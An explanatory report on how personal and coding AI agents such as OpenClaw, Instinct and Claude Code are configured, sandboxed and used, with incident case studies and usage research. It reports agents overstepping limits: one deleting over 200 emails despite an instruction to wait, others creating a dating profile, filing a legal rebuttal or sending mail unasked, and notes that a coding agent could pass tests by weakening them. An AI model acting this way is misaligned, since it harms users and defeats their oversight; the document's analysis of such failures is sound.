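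It can also keep a password or key out of the model's prompt. The model receives a placeholder, and a supported outgoing connection replaces it with the real value. A request that leaves by another route carries only the placeholder. This protects the secret but not the information it unlocks. If a service returns private data in response to a valid request, the model receives that data.

### Defaults for one trusted operator

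Most of this separation is optional. According to OpenClaw's documentation, sandboxing and execution approvals are off by default. With approvals off, the agent can run a command without first showing a permission prompt. The project explains, "Default OpenClaw is a trusted single-operator assistant."

There is a practical case for these defaults. The shop owner could already run any command on the computer, so asking the owner to approve the agent's commands does not protect the computer from its owner. A sandbox would also prevent the agent from saving the invoice in the tax folder unless the owner had first made that folder available inside the sandbox.

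This reasoning is weak because even a trustworthy owner's agent reads material from outside the shop that may not be trustworthy, including the plumber's email and every web page it opens. Trusting the owner justifies obeying the owner's instructions, but it doesn't make the rest of the prompt safe. Sandboxing would be a better default for an agent that reads email and can also run commands, even though some errands would then take more setting up.

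The single-operator assumption also limits sharing. The project warns that each Gateway is one trust domain, so it does not securely separate the people who use it. Version 2.0 lets several people work in a shared session, and owners can decide who may read, suggest changes or take part. These settings help colleagues stay out of each other's way, but the project does not offer them as protection against a hostile user. If two businesses share an office but do not trust each other, each needs its own Gateway, ideally under a separate operating-system account or on a separate computer.

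Brandon Vigliarolo criticised version 2.0 on all these points in a review for The Register on 31 August 2026, the day after its release. He noted that shared sessions lack network and file-system boundaries, that the sandbox does not start automatically, and that OpenClaw stores passwords and other secrets unencrypted on disk. His broader complaint was that the release made installation easier but was "not bringing security by default along with that accessibility".

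Easier installation changes who uses the software. In January a maintainer known as Shadow warned on Discord that the project was "far too dangerous" for anyone who couldn't use a command line. The difficult installation kept some of those people away. According to Pogorelec, version 2.0 also made setup stop a network installation that would expose OpenClaw without authentication.

The project's answer to people who need more protection is a hardened setup. The main differences are:

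| Area | Default | Hardened setup |
|---|---|---|
| Commands | Run without a sandbox | Run in a sandbox, usually with read-only access to the workspace |
| Approvals | Off | The owner chooses a restricted mode for each session, and full access requires administrator rights |
| Incoming messages | The Gateway challenges unknown senders | The same check, with a private network or identity check in front of the Gateway |
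| Roles | The owner has to configure them | People have no access unless a role grants it |
| Records | Message auditing needs to be switched on | Auditing is on, and activity data also goes to the organisation's security monitoring |

Commands in the sandbox have no network access by default, though one version of the sandbox allows connections to approved destinations. Owners can also run a security audit command that reports when their settings no longer match the hardened ones.

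These settings resolve the complaint about the sandbox for anyone who uses them. The remedy for the sharing problem is to use separate Gateways. The hardened setup includes keeping stored secrets behind references instead of writing them directly into the configuration, but it doesn't include encrypting them. Encryption would matter most if someone copied or stole the disk.

The disagreement is mainly about who should do this work. OpenClaw leaves owners to switch on protection if they need it, while Vigliarolo wants new users to have it from the start. VentureBeat suggested that organisations wanting a narrower boundary might prefer NanoClaw, an alternative that builds isolated containers into how its agents run.

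Neither the default nor the hardened setup helps if the code that enforces it has flaws. By 27 August 2026 OpenClaw had published 647 security advisories. The project cautions that this total is a poor measure of current risk because it includes flaws that have already been fixed. A project with few advisories may be safer, or it may just have received less scrutiny.

According to ClawBeat's *OpenClaw Completes Security Audit* (2026), an outside audit by the security firm Trail of Bits confirmed 24 vulnerabilities, two of high severity and none critical. The project fixed every flaw that required action. Some of the vulnerabilities arose because permissions did not carry over correctly from one step of a request to the next. The audit also showed that long-running tasks need repeated permission checks, because otherwise a task already under way might still use access that the owner has withdrawn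 from the agent.

### Giving the agent its own account

Hardening limits what an agent can do with its owner's identity, and the owner can also give the agent an identity of its own. 1Password, which makes a password manager, describes a customer who first installed OpenClaw on their main laptop and was alarmed by how much it could reach. The customer moved it to a dedicated Mac mini and gave the agent its own email address and 1Password account, as if it were a new employee.

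With this arrangement, the shop owner could forward the plumber's invoice to the agent's address instead of giving the agent access to the whole mailbox. The owner could share only the tax folder. Changes made through the agent's account would appear under its name, so the owner could tell them apart from their own. If something went wrong, the owner could close that account without losing access to their personal email.

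Separate accounts take effort to maintain, and some errands still need the owner's identity. For example, the agent can draft a message to the bank, but the bank may accept it only from the customer. Like narrower permissions, a separate account limits mistakes to whatever the owner has shared, though it does not prevent them. An owner who eventually shares everything to save time loses most of that protection.

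OpenAI has applied similar ideas on a larger scale. Lin reports that the company runs OpenClaw agents internally with full access to codebases and plugins. One of them, Androidclaw, works in a team's chat channels. RJ Marsan of OpenAI says it can respond to an alert about a broken build by finding the code change responsible and fixing it. In another of his examples, someone complains that "the streaming seems glitchy", and the agent traces the problem, writes a fix, publishes it with video evidence and merges it into the shared code. Marsan's account, a testimonial in a launch announcement, shows how much OpenAI lets the agent do but not how often its fixes fail.

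An agent that can merge code has far more reach than the one in the shop, so OpenAI surrounds it with more controls. *Securing persistent agents like OpenClaw at OpenAI* describes trusted control-plane services that manage the agents and a Codex sandbox that restricts what commands can reach. Automatic review checks work so that a person doesn't have to read every action. OpenAI also gives agents their own identities, so they can have their own permissions and appear separately in logs. For observability, it records enough activity for people to see what an agent did. By contrast, a personal installation with OpenClaw's defaults has no sandbox, asks for no approvals, and mostly acts as its owner.

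OpenAI also offers this approach to its customers. On Frontier, its platform for businesses, each agent has its own identity and permissions, and the customer decides which employees can use it, according to *Management for Agents*. When OpenAI announced that it would acquire Ona, which provides cloud environments for developers, it said organisations need control over where agents run, what they can access and how far their credentials extend. It also mentioned activity logs and a process for reviewing the agents' work.

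OpenClaw Enterprise began at OpenAI, which donated it to the foundation. Red Hat and NVIDIA have since helped develop it. Previously, the project had offered one product for everyone, from a person with a laptop to a large team, differing only in configuration. The enterprise version is also free, and it adds support for separate groups on one installation, with hard boundaries between trusted and untrusted work. In September, Lin described it as suitable for internal pilots, with version 1.0 due later in 2026.

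Individuals can now get a similar arrangement without buying and setting up a spare Mac. OpenAI's *How we build safety, security, and privacy into dots* (2026) describes dots, always-on agents that each have their own computer. Users can set rules for them, and a separate check runs before they act. A dot still works through the apps its user connects, so having its own computer does not narrow its access to a connected mailbox.

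## OpenClaw in inboxes and calendars: what people delegated and what went wrong

A personal assistant needs access to its user's email and calendar to be much use, wherever it runs. By February 2026, OpenClaw's early users were publicly describing what it had done with that access.

### Sorting, booking and bargaining

Some users have OpenClaw read busy WhatsApp groups and summarise what needs their attention, according to BBC Science Focus' *Calls, bills and life admin taken care of*. Others have given it a voice and a phone number so it can call restaurants and book tables. With access to an inbox, it can also file household bills and set up payments.

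Other jobs take several rounds of correspondence. Bret Greenstein, chief AI officer at the consulting firm West Monroe, had an agent arrange for a dry cleaner to collect some clothes. Goldman (2026), in *AI agents that do your work while you sleep sound great*, reports that the agent contacted the cleaner, settled the pickup by email, watched a doorbell camera to confirm that the clothes had gone, and then told Greenstein that the job was done. A mistake would probably have led to a missed collection.

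UNU repeats two stories with higher stakes, without naming the people involved. One developer's agent negotiated $4,200 off the price of a car by email while he slept. Another user's agent filed a legal rebuttal to an insurance company's refusal without being asked. Even if the rebuttal was good, it committed the user to a position in a dispute before the user had read it.

People who work with these agents often approve messages themselves before the agent sends them. Breeanna Whitehead, who builds AI systems for executives, told Goldman about a client who wanted to automate all communication with investors. The AI drafted well but could not detect when a funder was losing interest, so a person still had to decide whether to send each email. Greenstein would let an agent scan LinkedIn messages overnight but was unsure about letting it answer customer feedback while he slept.

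### What the user can take back

Whitehead and Greenstein both set the limit just before a message reaches somebody else. That is sensible because email tasks differ greatly in how far the user can undo them.

| Action | What it changes | How far the user can undo it |
|---|---|---|
| Reading | Nothing in the mailbox, though the provider of an outside model receives the text | The user can end the access but cannot recall text that has already left |
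| Sorting and archiving | Where messages sit | Fully, if the user can tell which ones moved |
| Drafting | Adds an unsent message | Fully, by deleting the draft |
| Scheduling | An event, and often other people's calendars | The user can move the event back, but guests may already have changed their plans |
| Sending | Somebody else's inbox | Hardly at all, beyond sending a correction |
| Deleting | Removes messages | Usually for a limited time, while the mail service keeps them in a bin |
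| Booking or agreeing | Creates an obligation | Only as far as the other party's terms allow |

Deleting is often easier to reverse than sending, although it looks like the most drastic of these actions. A user who notices within a day or two that 200 messages have gone can usually restore them, but can't remove an ill-judged email from an investor's inbox. Deletion does more harm when nobody notices in time, or when the system has no bin, as with some of the databases that coding agents have wiped.

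Alan Woodward, professor of cybersecurity at the University of Surrey, told BBC Science Focus that he could hardly believe people would give an agent "unfettered access" to their email and calendars. A daily digest needs only the access in the table's first row. An agent with full access to the account can also do everything in the other rows, and because OpenClaw's approvals are off by default, it may do so without stopping to ask.

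### Jack Luo's dating profile

Jack Luo, a 21-year-old computer science student in California, set up an OpenClaw agent to see what it could do. According to *Hot bots*, an AFP report in The Star (2026), Luo told the agent to join Moltbook, a social network for OpenClaw agents, and other platforms. The agent then created a profile for him on MoltMatch, a dating site where agents look for partners for their users, and started screening potential dates.

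Luo had not asked for a dating profile. He told AFP that he was looking for love, but the profile "doesn't really show who I actually am". It described him as someone who would build you a custom AI tool and then take you out at midnight to look at the city lights. He had no matches when AFP published its report in mid-February 2026.

AFP does not list the accounts Luo had connected, but his agent must at least have been able to register with a website and post there in his name. Andy Chun, a professor at Hong Kong Polytechnic University, said that MoltMatch limited agents to swiping, matching, messaging and tipping.

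UNU's summary of what appears to be the same case says the agent made the profile "on its own initiative" and omits Luo's instruction. Read literally, his phrase "other platforms" includes a dating site, especially one built for OpenClaw agents, so the agent did not disobey him. Much of the fault lay in the instruction, which did not limit the kind of site or its purpose.

The model's interpretation was also poor. A dating profile describes a person to strangers who may act on what they read, while an account on a forum for agents reveals little about the owner. A human assistant with the same instruction would probably have asked first, but Luo's permissions let the agent sign up without asking. A rule requiring approval before the agent opened any new account would have let Luo stop it, even without foreseeing that it might join a dating site.

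He could delete the profile, and because nobody had matched with him, little had spread beyond it. June Chong, a freelance model in Malaysia, was worse off. AFP found her photographs on one of the site's most popular profiles, under the name June Wu. Chong had no AI agent and did not use dating apps. Chun thought a person had probably linked an agent to a fake X account that used her pictures. If so, a person began the deception and the agent ran the resulting profile. Better instructions or permissions for Luo's agent would not have helped Chong, because she had not delegated anything to an agent.

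### Summer Yue's inbox

On 23 February 2026, Summer Yue described on X how an OpenClaw agent had deleted her email. Yue is director of alignment at Meta Superintelligence Labs and works on getting AI systems to do what people intend.

Yue asked the agent to check her inbox and suggest what it would archive or delete, and added, "don't action until I tell you to", according to TechBriefly's *OpenClaw AI agent ignores instructions, wipes 200 emails for Meta director* (2026). The agent, which ran on a Mac mini, had performed well for weeks on a test inbox before she connected it to her real one with permission to delete messages.

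OpenClaw deleted more than 200 emails without waiting for Yue's approval. She tried to stop it from her phone and failed. She wrote that she had to run to the Mac mini "like I was defusing a bomb".

Accounts of the damage vary. Goldman reports that the agent deleted the entire inbox, while OECD's *Meta AI Director's Emails Deleted by Rogue OpenClaw AI Agent* (2026), an AI-generated summary, reports that it deleted hundreds of emails. AI Incident Database's *Incident 1542* (2026) records only an attempt to delete emails. All three rely on Yue's own account of what happened on her computer, so it is fairly certain that the incident occurred but unclear how many emails were lost.

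The incident database also includes Yue's explanation that the agent lost her instruction during context compaction, when the harness shortened the conversation. Her real inbox was larger than the test one, and its contents presumably filled the context window. After compaction, the model still had its inbox task but no longer had her instruction to wait.

So the fault lay mainly in the harness and the permissions. A more capable model might have inferred that mass deletion needed approval, but it could not have followed an instruction missing from its prompt. Weeks of testing had not revealed the weakness, probably because the test inbox was too small to trigger it. Yue called it a "rookie mistake".

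An agent needs only read access to suggest which emails to delete. If Yue had given the agent a credential that could read mail but not delete it, the deletions would have failed no matter how much of the conversation the harness had dropped. Her messages telling the agent to stop also depended on how the model interpreted them, whereas ending the program on the Mac mini works regardless of what the model would have replied next.

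### What 73,093 Reddit posts record

Luo's and Yue's experiences made the news because they were strange, so they are a poor guide to ordinary use. *Value-Sensitive Delegation in Everyday AI Agent Use* (Ma, Yang and colleagues, 2026) takes a broader view, using Reddit posts by people who had used OpenClaw or tried to. It covers every kind of task, not only email.

They searched for the names OpenClaw, Clawdbot and Moltbot between 31 January and 26 April 2026 and collected 1,100,308 posts, about 96% of them comments. A language model screened these for first-person experience and kept 187,479. GPT-5 mini, a small OpenAI model, then read each remaining post and identified four things:

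- the value at stake, meaning something that mattered to the writer, such as privacy or low cost
- the part of the agent involved, such as the model, its memory or its access to files
- whether the writer described the value as met or not met
- the consequence the writer reported, if there was one.

The researchers dropped posts without valid labels and those that fell outside their list of 21 values. That left 73,093 posts, of which 44,767 reported a consequence.

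People checked the screening model's work on 50 posts. Of the posts it kept, 90% were first-person accounts, and it found 78% of the first-person accounts that people had identified. Six coders working in pairs then reviewed GPT-5 mini's labels on 400 posts. The model's labels matched the human ones 90% to 99% of the time, depending on the question. Scores varied much more, from 0.60 to 0.92 out of 1, when rare categories were given the same weight as common ones.

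Two problems weaken these checks. The coders could see the model's labels as they made their own decisions, which may have made them more likely to agree. The researchers had also used the same 400 posts to develop their categories, so the results do not measure the error rate across the other 72,000 or so.

Overall, writers described the value at stake as met in 54.6% of posts. The rate depended heavily on what consequence they were writing about:

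| Consequence reported | Posts | Value met |
|---|---|---|
| Time saved or lost | 5,332 | 76.1% |
| Task effectiveness: whether the agent did the job, and how well | 18,646 | 67.7% |
| Resource burden: money and other metered resources | 6,955 | 34.7% |
| Supervision: the effort of watching and managing the agent | 1,914 | 29.4% |
| Risk exposure: harm suffered or clearly expected | 1,026 | 10.7% |

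The last row covers posts about risk exposure, which make up only 2.3% of those that reported a consequence, so it does not show that OpenClaw harmed nine users in ten. The low score largely follows from the category's definition, since it consists of posts about harm. Ma and colleagues read a sample and found that writers mostly described access they had granted rather than damage they had suffered. One was "afraid to connect it to my company's data and tools".

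The figure for task effectiveness also combines posts about two different concerns. Writers described the value as met in 93.0% of the posts about what the agent could do for them on its own, but in 53.6% of those about whether it would keep working. One user complained that the agent never moved from "planning" to "doing", however often they approved its plan. Reliability matters more to someone who depends on an agent to answer email, because an agent that replies on most days can be worse than no agent if the user has stopped checking.

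The researchers also compared the score for each group of values with the score they would expect given the parts of the agent discussed in that group's posts. Values related to the agent's independence scored 17 percentage points above expectation, while those related to what it could access, such as privacy and security, scored almost 11 points below. Differences in how well parts of OpenClaw worked therefore don't fully explain the gap.

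Many of the complaints about cost concerned work that nobody had requested. By default, OpenClaw reads a checklist every 30 minutes to see whether anything needs doing, which UNU calls a heartbeat. That makes 48 a day, and one Reddit user discovered that each was a paid call to Sonnet, one of Anthropic's Claude models.

Values concerning supervision went unmet more often than not in all six groups, but some arrangements were much less tiresome than others. Ma and colleagues distinguish a gate, which the user sets once and which stays in force, from a request, which someone has to answer while the agent is working. One user kept a single gate on outgoing messages, "nothing sends without a human", and had no other decision to make. Another could not stop a Mac mini from showing permission prompts for steps they had already authorised. A third ran OpenClaw on a machine without a screen, where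 the approval dialogs never appeared.

Yue's instruction "don't action until I tell you to" was meant to make the agent wait for approval, but it existed only as text in the conversation. Ma and colleagues recommend that approvals last for the scope the user has granted, and that approval requests arrive through the same channel as the user's other messages. For email, that suggests letting the agent read and draft freely while the harness holds every outgoing message until a person approves it.

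The study cannot show how common these experiences are among OpenClaw's users. It counts posts, so one person with a complaint may appear many times, and people with nothing notable to report had less reason to post. The people posting were early adopters, and their last posts came four months before version 2.0. The large differences between categories are more trustworthy than any single percentage, especially for the rarer categories, where the automated labels were least reliable.

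### Instinct: an assistant on someone else's computer

Instinct spares its users the installation and much of the configuration. Heath (2026) reported in August that early users often described it as "OpenClaw for normal people". By late September the company had raised $1 billion at a $10 billion valuation (Constantin, 2026).

Instinct does work similar to what OpenClaw's users delegate. Bhatia (2026), in *I've been using an AI agent for a month*, describes asking Instinct over WhatsApp to track flight prices, claim missing airline points and deal with customer support. It also had access to Bhatia's Gmail account and sent a summary of important emails each morning. Instinct can also phone businesses, and since 2 August EU rules have required such systems to tell people that they are not human.

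Instinct's assistant can have access as broad as OpenClaw's, but the company holds that access. Instinct's *Privacy Policy* (2026) says that a user who links a Google account gives the service access to Gmail, Calendar, Drive and several other products. Users may also supply payment details and passwords that let the assistant sign in to other accounts for them. The company may train its AI models on what users tell the assistant unless they opt out, but not on information that comes directly from Google's workplace products.

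Instinct's terms also appoint the service as the user's agent and authorise it to enter into binding agreements and transactions on the user's behalf, according to the AI company Vellum. Air Canada had to answer for its chatbot's statement, but Instinct's terms shift responsibility towards the user, because someone who has authorised the service to make agreements will find it harder to disown one. Yet Instinct tells users in its privacy policy not to rely on the assistant for actions that require financial or legal judgement, as many binding agreements do.

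The one mistake in Bhatia's month came when Instinct sent a reply to a company's press representative without explicit approval, while Bhatia was still working on it. This caused no harm. The permissions allowed sending, and either the model treated an unfinished exchange as consent or the harness did not require clear confirmation. Bhatia has since told Instinct always to ask first. Yue thought she had the same kind of protection, and Bhatia's will work only if the service enforces it outside the conversation.

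Stopping the agent also works differently. Yue could run to her Mac mini, but Instinct runs on its own computer, which the user never sees. Users can cut off its access to Google in the settings or by asking the assistant, though the settings are safer if the assistant is already ignoring messages. Bhatia warns that disconnecting Gmail does not automatically delete the emails Instinct has stored. To have them deleted, users must request it or close their account.

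OpenClaw's owner can choose a sandbox, a separate mailbox or a different model, but has to maintain that setup. Instinct makes most of those decisions for its users. This is probably safer for someone who would otherwise run OpenClaw with its defaults, but it gives a careful user fewer ways to limit the agent.

### China's limits on OpenClaw

In March 2026, Chinese government agencies and state-owned companies, including the largest banks, received notices warning them against installing OpenClaw on office devices. Several told staff to report any copies they had already installed, for security checks and possible removal, according to Bloomberg Law's *China Moves to Curb OpenClaw AI Use at Banks, State Agencies* (2026). The Star's *China moves to curb use of OpenClaw AI at banks, state agencies* (2026) adds that some employees could not install it even on personal phones that used the company's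 network.

The details came from unnamed people familiar with the notices, and Reuters could not immediately verify them (Parashuraman, 2026, *China moves to curb use of OpenClaw AI at banks, state agencies*). Official bodies also issued public warnings. Tom's Hardware's *China bans OpenClaw from government computers and issues security guidelines* reports that the industry ministry's vulnerability database published security guidelines for OpenClaw, and that the central bank separately warned about AI in finance. The word "bans" in that headline is a little strong, because many of the notices warned rather than prohibited.

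Keeping an agent off a bank's computers is a blunt measure, but it prevents the agent from inheriting an employee's access on those machines. The rule about phones applies the same precaution to devices that connect to the bank's network but are not owned by the bank.

UNU reports, however, that local governments in Shenzhen and other Chinese manufacturing centres issued draft measures to build industries around OpenClaw. In the week of the restrictions, Tencent announced a set of products based on OpenClaw that work with WeChat, its messaging app.

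The two policies are compatible if the aim is to keep OpenClaw away from sensitive systems while companies develop it elsewhere. The regulators' alerts are consistent with that aim. According to IAPP's *Notes from the Asia-Pacific region*, the alerts required companies to restrict access to sensitive data, strengthen access controls and keep audit logs. They also banned "unprotected use" in finance and other key industries, wording that would still allow a bank to run an agent with those protections in place.

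## Claude Code: what a coding agent does between instruction and result

Coding suits agents better than email does because failed tests reveal many of their mistakes. Programmers were also the first to delegate work to agents on a large scale. According to Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), software engineering accounted for nearly half of the tool calls made through the company's public API in early 2026.

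### One bug, from complaint to pull request

Suppose a developer looks after the website of a small bookshop. Delivery should be free on orders of £50 or more, but a customer who spent exactly £50 has complained about a £3.95 charge. The developer opens Claude Code in the folder that holds the site's code and types: "We charge delivery on orders of exactly £50. It should be free. Fix it and open a pull request."

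The folder is a repository, which contains a project's files and the history of changes to them. A program called Git keeps that history. Developers record a set of related changes as a commit, usually on a branch, a line of work separate from the main version. They open a pull request to ask colleagues to review the branch before its changes join the main version.

| Step | What the agent does | What a chatbot would leave to the programmer |
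|---|---|---|
| Search | Looks for "delivery" across the project and finds 14 files | Working out where the rule is |
| Read | Opens three files and finds a line that makes delivery free above £50 | Choosing which code to paste into the chat |
| Plan | Settles on changing "more than 50" to "50 or more" and adding a test for an order of exactly £50 | Judging whether the suggested fix suits the rest of the code |
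| Edit | Changes the line and writes the test | Putting the new code in the right place |
| Test | Runs the project's tests, and one fails | Deciding which tests to run, and running them |
| Read the failure | Traces it to the basket page, which has its own copy of the rule | Seeing the failure and reporting it to the chatbot |
| Try again | Makes the basket page use the corrected rule, then reruns the tests, which all pass | Deciding whether to go on, and repeating the earlier steps |
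| Commit | Chooses which changes to record and describes them | Both choices |
| Pull request | Uploads the branch and writes a summary for the reviewer | Deciding that the work is ready for others to see |

Anthropic's *How Claude Code works* groups such steps into three phases: gathering context, taking action and verifying the results. The phases overlap. The agent looked at the basket page, which the developer never mentioned, only because a test failed. The same cycle lets Claude models search software for security flaws.

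The failed test compares the total on the basket page with the amount charged at the checkout. After the first edit, the basket still added £3.95, but the checkout did not. The agent could have made the test pass by correcting the basket page or weakening the test. A reviewer should therefore check any change to an existing test at least as closely as the fix.

Tests also miss cases that nobody thought to test. A customer with a 10% discount on £55 of books pays £49.50, and the developer's request doesn't specify whether they should pay for delivery. The shop will apply whichever rule the agent happened to code unless the agent asks or a reviewer notices.

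*Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (Demirer, Musolff and Yang, 2026) notes that developers who use chatbots typically copy and paste the suggested code. Copying is tedious, but it gives developers a chance to see every line before it enters the project. With an agent, a person may not read the code until the pull request.

### Instruction files and subagents

The agent found the bookshop's test command in CLAUDE.md, a file of project instructions that Claude Code adds to the model's context at the start of each session. Claude Code can also read AGENTS.md, a similar file that developers write for other coding agents. Anthropic suggests adding a rule to CLAUDE.md when Claude makes the same mistake a second time, and keeping the file under 200 lines because the model follows long files less reliably. Specific entries such as "Run npm test before committing" work better than general ones such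 as "Test your changes".

Anthropic recommends CLAUDE.md for rules that must survive the kind of compaction that lost Summer Yue's instruction to wait. But the file is only text that the model reads, and if two entries conflict, Claude may follow either. To block an action regardless of the model's output, the developer needs either a rule in the settings or a hook, which is ordinary code that runs before a tool call. The bookshop's developer could write "never touch the live database" in CLAUDE.md, but keeping the database password off the machine would be safer.

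For larger jobs, Claude Code can hand part of the work to a subagent, which runs its own loop with a separate context window and returns a summary. Anthropic provides one called Explore that can search and read code but has no tools for writing or editing files. If forty files mentioned delivery, Explore could read them all without filling the main conversation with their contents. The main agent would work from the summary, so it could miss details the summary left out.

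Subagents inherit the main conversation's permission rules, but most lack the tool for asking the user questions. A subagent that came across the discount problem would have to report it to the main agent or pick an answer itself.

### What the developer can undo

Most of the bookshop fix is easy to reverse. Git can undo a commit, and the main version doesn't change until somebody merges the branch. Claude Code also saves a copy of each file before editing it and creates a checkpoint at every user prompt. A developer who dislikes the result can press Esc twice to see a list of earlier points and return to one.

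Checkpoints cover changes that Claude makes with its file-editing tools, but not changes made by shell commands, so rewinding will not restore a file that a command deleted. Rewinding doesn't reverse most subagents' edits either. Anthropic tells users to keep using Git for permanent history, but Git can restore only what it has recorded, so uncommitted work may still be lost.

Neither Git nor a checkpoint can reverse a change to an outside system. If the agent resets the orders database before running the tests, and the settings point to the live shop instead of a test copy, it will erase real orders that the shop can recover only from a backup. The pull request also reaches an outside system. The developer can close it, but if the branch contained a password, they still have to change that password.

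Anthropic estimated that 0.8% of agents' actions through its public interface were irreversible, or about 8,000 of the 998,481 tool calls in its sample. Claude judged whether each action was irreversible from the context of the call, and could not always tell a real action from a test.

### What the agent can reach

Fixing the delivery bug required access to the project folder, the test command and permission to open a pull request. On the developer's own machine, Claude Code inherits much more access from the developer, as OpenClaw does from its owner. It needs permission to work with files outside the project folder, but its shell access covers "any command you could run", as Anthropic puts it, including one that publishes a new version of the site. MCP servers and a browser extension let it use other systems the developer has connected. Anthropic warns that a compromised agent with open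 network access could send an outsider stored SSH keys, which give access to other computers.

An OpenClaw owner at home mostly puts personal accounts at risk, but a developer using Claude Code often has keys to an employer's systems that hold other people's data, so a mistake can also affect customers. The permission mode determines how much the agent can do without asking. In current versions, a classifier reviews most actions by default.

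### Codex, the nearest equivalent

OpenAI's Codex does the same kind of work as Claude Code, using the loop that Bolin described. Demirer and colleagues note that developers can work with either product interactively or assign it a larger task to complete alone. Osmani's *Agentic Autonomy Levels* lists similar features for both, including subagents, code review and scheduled work.

It is hard to tell whether Codex or Claude Code has more users. Amplifying's *Coding Agents Index* recorded 10.9 million weekly downloads of Codex and 8.2 million of Claude Code in August 2026 from npm, a public registry of software packages. These are downloads, not users, and npm is not the preferred way to install Claude Code.

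Amplifying's count of public code seems to show the opposite, but it can't rank the two either. Its *State of the Coding Agent Market* (2026) attributed 83% of 225.8 million visible commits and pull requests on GitHub to Claude Code as of 1 December. Amplifying counts Codex's work in pull requests, each of which can contain many commits. Claude Code can also add a line to its commits that credits Claude, which makes its work easier to find.

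### How long people leave it alone

In its February 2026 study, Anthropic measured how long Claude Code ran before it finished, asked a question or was interrupted by the user. The company used records of interactive sessions from late 2025 and early 2026. Privacy rules prevented the researchers from reading the sessions, so Claude classified the contents.

The median run lasted about 45 seconds. The 99.9th percentile, the length that only one run in a thousand exceeds, rose from under 25 minutes in late September to over 45 minutes in early January, then fell somewhat as the number of users doubled. The increase was steady and did not jump when new models came out. Anthropic takes this as a sign that better models were only part of the cause, and that people were also trusting the agent more and giving it more ambitious work. Run length is only a rough measure of autonomy, because a faster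 model finishes sooner and slow tests can lengthen a simple job.

People with fewer than 50 sessions let Claude Code approve all its actions automatically in about 20% of sessions, compared with over 40% for those who had reached 750 sessions. Interruptions also rose, from 5% of runs for people with about ten sessions to around 9% for more experienced users. Anthropic's explanation is that newcomers check each action before it runs and so rarely need to interrupt, while experienced users let the agent work and step in when something goes wrong.

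That is plausible, but experienced users may also interrupt more because they attempt harder tasks, as Anthropic acknowledges. The comparison covers only people who signed up after 19 September 2025, so anyone who had reached 750 sessions when the study came out had averaged about five a day. Such heavy users may have worked differently from the start. The interruption rate shows that people were watching some of the time, but not how many serious mistakes they missed.

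At the time of the study, Claude Code asked users to approve each action unless they changed the settings. A classifier now does most of this checking by default, so for new users the agent starts with much of the independence that users in the study had to choose to give it.

Claude Code also stopped on its own to ask for clarification, more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest. The most common reason, at 35% of stops, was to offer a choice between approaches. In another 13%, the agent asked about a vague request, as it should in the discount problem. In 12%, it asked for missing credentials or access.

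### Who decides, and who gets good results

Anthropic's second study, *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026), examined who makes the decisions during a session. Anthropic used a model to identify the important decisions in about 400,000 interactive sessions from about 235,000 people, dating from October 2025 to April 2026. The model classified each decision as planning (what to do and what counts as done) or execution (which files to change and which commands to run). On average, people made about 70% of the planning decisions but 20% of the execution decisions.

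The bookshop fix follows this pattern. The developer decided that delivery should be free at £50, and the agent decided nearly everything else. How to handle the discount is a planning decision, because it concerns what the shop charges, but the agent could make it while writing one line of code, and the developer might never know there was a decision to make.

The model also rated each user's expertise at the task, based on how precisely they gave directions, what they asked Claude to check, and whether they corrected Claude or Claude corrected them. By this definition, an accountant who has never used Python can be an expert if they specify exactly which accounting rules a script must enforce.

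More expert users got more work from each instruction. A typical novice prompt led to about five actions, and a typical expert prompt led to about twelve. Anthropic counted a session as a verified success if the user appeared to have achieved their aim and there was firm evidence, such as passing tests or a commit. Novices met that standard in 15% of sessions, compared with 28% to 33% for users rated intermediate or higher. These rates look low partly because many useful sessions leave no such evidence. When a session ran into trouble, novices gave up 19% of the time, compared with 5% to 7% for everyone else.

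Occupation made less difference. In sessions that produced code, people in software jobs had a verified success 34% of the time, compared with 29% for people in other jobs.

Anthropic compared sessions of similar kind and value, which rules out some other explanations for the link between expertise and success. But the model scored both from the same transcript. If a session goes badly and Claude keeps correcting the user, the user will look less expert, so some of the link may come from the scoring.

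In both cases Anthropic was studying its own product, using its own models as judges and data that outsiders can't inspect. It also has a commercial interest in one of its February conclusions, that regulators should not require people to approve every action. Figures taken directly from the software, such as run lengths and approval settings, are more reliable than the models' judgements of expertise or success.

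### Twice the pull requests, a third more releases

A successful session may still produce code that nobody uses. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) tracks what happened to code at a mid-sized software company. In June 2025 the company's chief technology officer set a target of doubling merged pull requests per engineer within a year. The company supplied records of 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests but took no part in the analysis. Its developers first used Cursor, another AI coding tool, and later mostly Claude Code.

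Pull requests per active developer rose 2.09-fold, from 21.2 a month in early 2025 to 44.3 in April 2026. To estimate how much of this came from AI, He and colleagues compared the change in each developer's output after they started using the tools with the change among coworkers whose AI use stayed the same. Their main estimate is that the tools multiplied output by about 1.5. The rest of the increase occurred among all developers at once in early 2026, and the data are not enough to determine whether AI caused it.

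Most of the gain came as developers used the tools more, rather than when they first adopted them. The heaviest users roughly tripled their output and light users gained nothing, though productive developers may use AI more. The company's monthly spending on Claude Code rose from $42 to $856 per developer between July 2025 and April 2026.

Developers do not seem to have met the target by splitting up their work, since the median pull request grew from 35 lines to 61. The share of pull requests that reversed earlier changes did not rise, though He and colleagues caution that this measure misses many defects. In *Investigating Autonomous Agent Contributions in the Wild*, Popescu, Gros and colleagues (2026) found that agent-written code in open-source projects is later changed more than human-written code.

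Demirer and colleagues followed the work further, from lines of code to finished releases. They studied more than 100,000 developers on GitHub and matched each one who adopted an AI tool with a similarly active developer from a year earlier. Their estimates combine the effects of autocomplete, agents that work alongside the developer and agents that work alone:

| Output | Multiple of the level without AI tools |
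|---|---|
| Lines of code | 17.3 |
| Files changed | 3.9 |
| Commits | 2.8 |
| Pull requests | 2.5 |
| Projects worked on | 1.5 |
| Releases | 1.3 |

They explain the decline with a model in which each stage combines the output of the stage before with work done at that stage, such as review. If the earlier stage produces *A* times as much and the other work stays the same, output at the next stage grows by a factor of

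(*θA*^*ρ* + 1 − *θ*)^(1/*ρ*), where *ρ* = (*σ* − 1)/*σ*.

Here *θ* measures how much a stage depends on the previous stage's output, and *σ* measures how easily that output can replace work at the stage itself. Demirer and colleagues estimate *σ* at 0.25, so extra code is a poor substitute for review. If *θ* is 0.5, doubling the supply of code raises the next stage's output by about 21%, and an unlimited supply would raise it by only 26%. To get much more from the agent, a team would also have to add review capacity or speed up each review.

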